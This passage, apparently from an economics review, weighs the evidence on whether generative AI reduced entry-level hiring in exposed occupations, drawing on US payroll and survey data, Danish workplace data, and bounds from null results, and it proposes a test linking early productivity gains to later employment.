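Controlling for education changes the estimates most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the estimate for the youngest workers shrinks by half and becomes only weakly significant. In a second sample, which requires firms to have records from 2021 rather than 2018, it shrinks from −19.3 to −5.9, and the smaller figure could easily be zero.

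Which estimate is better depends on what the education control removes. AI may be good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, in which case the control removes part of AI's own effect. Or the pandemic may have harmed recent graduates' education, in which case the control removes an unrelated cause. These explanations are hard to separate because in every occupation in the least exposed fifth, at most 35% of workers have degrees. But education can't explain the whole pattern, because even among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in the most exposed ones and grew in the least exposed.

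Employment in exposed occupations also followed a different trend before ChatGPT. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 percentage points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the decline only reversed the pandemic boom, a reversal that was roughly complete by November 2022. The other 17 points took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level, which a return to normal wouldn't explain.

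Interest rates could also explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring, because they began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. *Looking for the Ladder*, from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, raised this objection. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, the Canaries researchers' reply from February 2026, argues that rates don't explain the fall well. In the August revision, controlling for an occupation's sensitivity to interest rates changes the estimate only from −17.9 to −17.8. But the measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how rising rates affected office work.

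The February analysis also found that, with the broadest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab concludes that factors other than AI probably caused the earlier part. In the more recent *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the same researchers acknowledge that estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on the details of the method. The November 2025 version's headline figure, 16%, was an estimate of this kind.

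The size of the gap also depends on the data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, young people's employment grew about 2 points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, and the true difference could be zero. In the ADP data, the gap for the same period is 13 points. Both sources show similar gaps, of more than 20 points, in professional, information and financial services. They differ mainly in education, health care and public administration. The decline in private office work is therefore probably real, but the ADP figures may overstate the effect on young people generally, because some may have found similar jobs at employers outside the sample.

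### Evidence from other records

Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026) used US government records that cover employers much more completely than ADP's data. The records don't give workers' occupations, so the study compared combinations of industry and state. In the most exposed fifth of these combinations, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them, while it was stable in less exposed industries. Tucker estimates that interest-rate changes could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline.

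Tucker found that the drop in hiring began immediately after ChatGPT's release. This makes AI a less likely cause of the early decline, because few firms could have reorganized entry-level work around a chatbot within weeks, though some may have hired less because they expected AI to improve. Tucker also found signs that trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

In a March 2026 study, Anthropic found no systematic increase in unemployment among workers in the most exposed jobs compared with workers who had no exposure. The study used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, and could detect a difference of about one percentage point. It would therefore have detected a rise in unemployment in exposed jobs from 3% to 6%, but not a small rise.

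Unemployment figures can miss a fall in entry-level hiring, because a graduate who has never worked has no previous occupation to report. Anthropic also counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs each month. Their rate of entry into highly exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, though this result was barely statistically significant. There was no such fall among older workers. Some young people may instead have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or returned to school.

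Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues (2026) compared workers within the same firms and found that early-career employment fell in both the United States and the European Union after 2022, with larger relative declines in more exposed jobs. These results make it less likely that the gap comes from the particular firms that use ADP. But they all compare more exposed jobs with less exposed ones, and the two groups differ in many ways besides exposure to AI.

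### Danish workplaces that adopted AI

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, avoid part of that problem by comparing AI users with non-users in the same occupations. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including customer support, software development and journalism. They linked the answers to government records of earnings and hours.

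Two years after ChatGPT's release, workers who used chatbots had about the same earnings and hours as they would have had without them. Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out average effects larger than 2% in either direction, and found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations they studied or among daily users.

Employment of young Danes in exposed occupations had fallen, as it had in the United States, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others, even where employers also provided training and their own chatbots. If firms that adopted chatbots had directly replaced young workers with them, employment should have fallen faster at those firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't run the same test because ADP doesn't reveal which firms are in their data. They did find larger declines in US states where people use Claude more, but those states may differ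 in many other ways.

The Danish comparison also has limits. At workplaces that offered no encouragement, tools or training, about 40% of workers had tried a chatbot for work and about 7% used one daily, so the comparison is partly between heavier and lighter users. A firm can also hire fewer people because a competitor uses AI, or because it expects to adopt AI soon, and comparing adopters with other firms would miss both effects. The records end in December 2024, before coding agents became common.

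Work did change in ways that don't appear in pay or hours. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks. At workplaces with active AI policies, 17% of users reported new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8% elsewhere. Early time savings that workers spend on other tasks won't reduce employment until the employer decides it doesn't need those tasks either.

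### How much the null results allow

A study that finds no significant effect may still be compatible with a large one. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, ask whether existing results rule out an extreme case in which employers cut an hour of employment for every hour that workers say AI saves them.

This extreme is small for now because workers still use AI for few of their hours. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed American adults used generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their work hours and reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2%. An hour of AI use therefore saves about 0.36 hours of work.

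Suppose workers in exposed occupations use AI for 15% of their hours and other workers use it for 2%. If employers cut employment by the full amount of time saved, employment in exposed occupations would fall by about 4.7% relative to the others (0.36 × the 13-point difference in use). A study can exclude this possibility only if it can rule out a relative decline that large, which is hard because employment also changes for many other reasons.

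Meng and Chen write the response of employment in an occupation as

change in log employment = −q × (share of work hours spent with AI),

where q = 0 means that no saved time became job losses, and full conversion means that q equals the hours saved per hour of AI use. They reworked two earlier comparisons with data from the Current Population Survey. In the first, which followed a study by the Budget Lab at Yale, the data allow values of q up to 0.39, while full conversion requires only 0.36. In the second they allow values up to 0.45, and full conversion requires 0.35. Neither comparison rules out full conversion.

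They also compared employment growth across 686 occupations between May 2022 and May 2025, adjusting for wages and broad occupational group. Each additional standard deviation of observed exposure was associated with 0.7% less employment growth, plus or minus about 1.5%. Under their assumptions, full conversion would have led to 1.2% to 1.4% less growth. The estimate is about halfway between no conversion and full conversion, and the data are compatible with both.

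These calculations rely on strong assumptions. Meng and Chen infer the hours people spend using AI in each occupation from its observed exposure, and they assume that an hour of AI use has the same effect on employment everywhere. They also made several choices after seeing the results. The first comparison comes close to excluding full conversion, so slightly more precise data might exclude it. But they are right that a null result from a period when AI saved about 2% of working time is weak evidence of what employers will do when it saves 15%.

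A small saving in total labor can also have a large effect on a small group. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the dashboard's sample in November 2022. If employers saved 1.4% of all labor, entirely from this age group, its employment would fall by about 19% (1.4/7.4), assuming its members work average hours. The match with the actual gap is a coincidence, because that gap covers only exposed occupations. But small savings can be consistent with both stable total employment and a steep fall in entry-level hiring.

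### Why hiring of novices fell

In the support study, the least skilled agents gained 30% and the most skilled gained little. Less experienced programmers also gained more from coding assistants than experienced ones. If larger gains made workers more attractive to employers, firms should have hired more beginners in these jobs, but in the United States they seem to have hired fewer.

One explanation, that the tool replaced experience, mostly conflicts with the ADP records. The support assistant passed on what the best agents knew, so a new agent could soon do as well as someone with months of practice. If this made experience less valuable, employers should prefer beginners, who cost less, and experienced workers should lose their pay advantage. Instead, employment of experienced workers in exposed jobs held up, and starting pay rose modestly faster for older people hired into exposed jobs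 than for those hired into other jobs. For young people, starting pay had no clear link with exposure.

Some Danish evidence fits this explanation better. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users were more likely than other workers to have changed occupation, especially to IT support and office work, which don't require formal qualifications. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who switched than for other employed people. Chatbots may have helped them do jobs in which they had little experience. But people who try new tools early may also be more willing to change jobs, and there were too few switchers to affect average earnings.

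Another explanation is that the tool replaced the beginner's tasks. Suppose a beginner solves 10 cases a day alone and 13 with an assistant, an expert solves 20 either way, and a later version of the software solves 11 by itself. The assistant raises the beginner's output by 30% and doesn't change the expert's, but the beginner with the assistant solves only 2 more cases than the later software does alone, while the expert solves 9 more. In this example, the worker who gains most is also the easiest to replace, because the tool helps her most with work it can nearly do without her.

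The age pattern in the ADP records supports this explanation. The decline associated with automated use is largest for the youngest workers and shrinks with age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also scored occupations by how much they rely on codified knowledge, learned from textbooks and written procedures, and on tacit knowledge, learned through practice. Young people's employment grew more slowly where codified knowledge mattered more, and experienced workers' employment grew faster where tacit knowledge mattered more. Only the second link remains significant after controlling for education.

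The ADP results may partly reflect a general slowdown in hiring rather than who benefits from AI. Firms across the US economy have been hiring and dismissing fewer people, which affects first-time job seekers much more than people who already have jobs. Meng and Chen report that young workers in exposed jobs suffered similar relative declines during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, long before generative AI. But a general slowdown doesn't fully explain the ADP results, because young people's hiring fell more in exposed jobs than in other jobs. The same divergence appears among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree.

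The trials and the employment data also group workers differently. The support study defined novices as people new to the job, while the payroll study sorts people by age. A 40-year-old who has just become a support agent is a novice, and a 25-year-old may have done the job for four years. Data on how long people have worked in an occupation would give a better test. If the tool replaces experience, beginners should make up a growing share of new hires, and the extra pay for experience should shrink. If it replaces beginners' tasks, their share should fall, and the cases left for people should become harder.

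If AI caused the fall in hiring at all, the evidence favors the loss of novices' tasks over the other explanation. The Danish results are the main reason to doubt that AI was the cause. They are also a reason not to treat novices' large gains in early trials as good or bad news for them.

If AI is taking over novices' tasks, demand for experienced workers may not last in its present form. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models an economy where beginners learn by working alongside experts. Beginners exchange their labor for this training because they have no savings and can't borrow against future earnings. When machines take over some of the beginners' tasks, the best experts need fewer beginners.

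In Ide's model, output rises at first because the machines are more productive. But some beginners learn from less able experts and later become less able experts themselves. The best practices therefore spread more slowly, and growth can fall even if the number of entry-level jobs doesn't. The outcome reverses if AI lets each of the best experts run so many more projects that they take on more beginners in total. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the case of lower growth better, but no one has yet tracked where the missing recruits went to work or whom they learned from.

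### The missing test

None of these studies tests directly whether early gains predict later employment. They relate employment to exposure, to AI use or to adoption by a firm, and none of these is a measured gain. A direct test would measure the gain in many occupations at one date, wait several years, and then estimate

change in log employment = α + β × ln(1 + g) + γ × s + controls + error.

Here g is the early gain in output per worker, and s is the share of the occupation's work that the software could do alone at the same date. The controls would include earlier employment growth, education and wages.

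In the demand model used for the support desk, employment is proportional to output per worker raised to the power e − 1, where e is the elasticity of demand. So the coefficient β should equal e − 1 on average, as long as people still do the work.

- If early gains measure later replacement one for one, β should be close to −1.
- If tools usually raise the demand for workers, β should be above zero.
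- If machines help until they can do the whole job, g should predict little, and occupations where s is close to 1 should lose the most.
- If firms and governments determine the outcome, β and γ should differ between places with different taxes, wages or rules.

Researchers have far too few occupations to estimate this. Suppose gains have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points across occupations, everyone uses the tools all the time, and employment varies by about 20% for other reasons, roughly what the precision of Meng and Chen's regression implies. The standard error of β is then about 0.2/(0.1 × √n) for n occupations. With four occupations, it would be 1, too large to distinguish complete replacement from no effect. About a hundred occupations would be enough, since the standard error would fall to 0.2.

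The test is harder when people use AI for only some of their work. If they use it for a tenth of their hours, employers' savings differ between occupations by about one point instead of ten, and the standard error with a hundred occupations rises to 2. Researchers would therefore need to record how many hours people use AI in each occupation, and they may have to wait until use has grown.

The gains also have to be measured precisely. Cui and colleagues' estimate for programmers had a standard error of about 10 points, as large as the assumed differences between occupations. If the estimates for every occupation had random errors of that size, the estimated β would shrink by about half, and complete replacement would look like half replacement.

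A good test would run a randomized trial in each occupation with three arms: people working alone, people with AI, and AI alone. The first two arms would measure g, and the third would measure s. The trials would have to include jobs where nobody expects a gain, because researchers have so far mostly studied work that language models do well. Researchers would then track employment separately for new and experienced workers, and count freelancers as well as employees.

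They should also check whether the early gains correlate with employment growth from before the tools existed. In Meng and Chen's regression without the adjustment for broad occupational groups, exposure is associated with 2.7% less employment growth after May 2022, which is clearly different from zero. But the same regression for 2016 to 2019 gives 1.6% less, with a margin of error that only just includes zero. A forecaster who saw only the later figure might have blamed AI for a decline that had begun years earlier.
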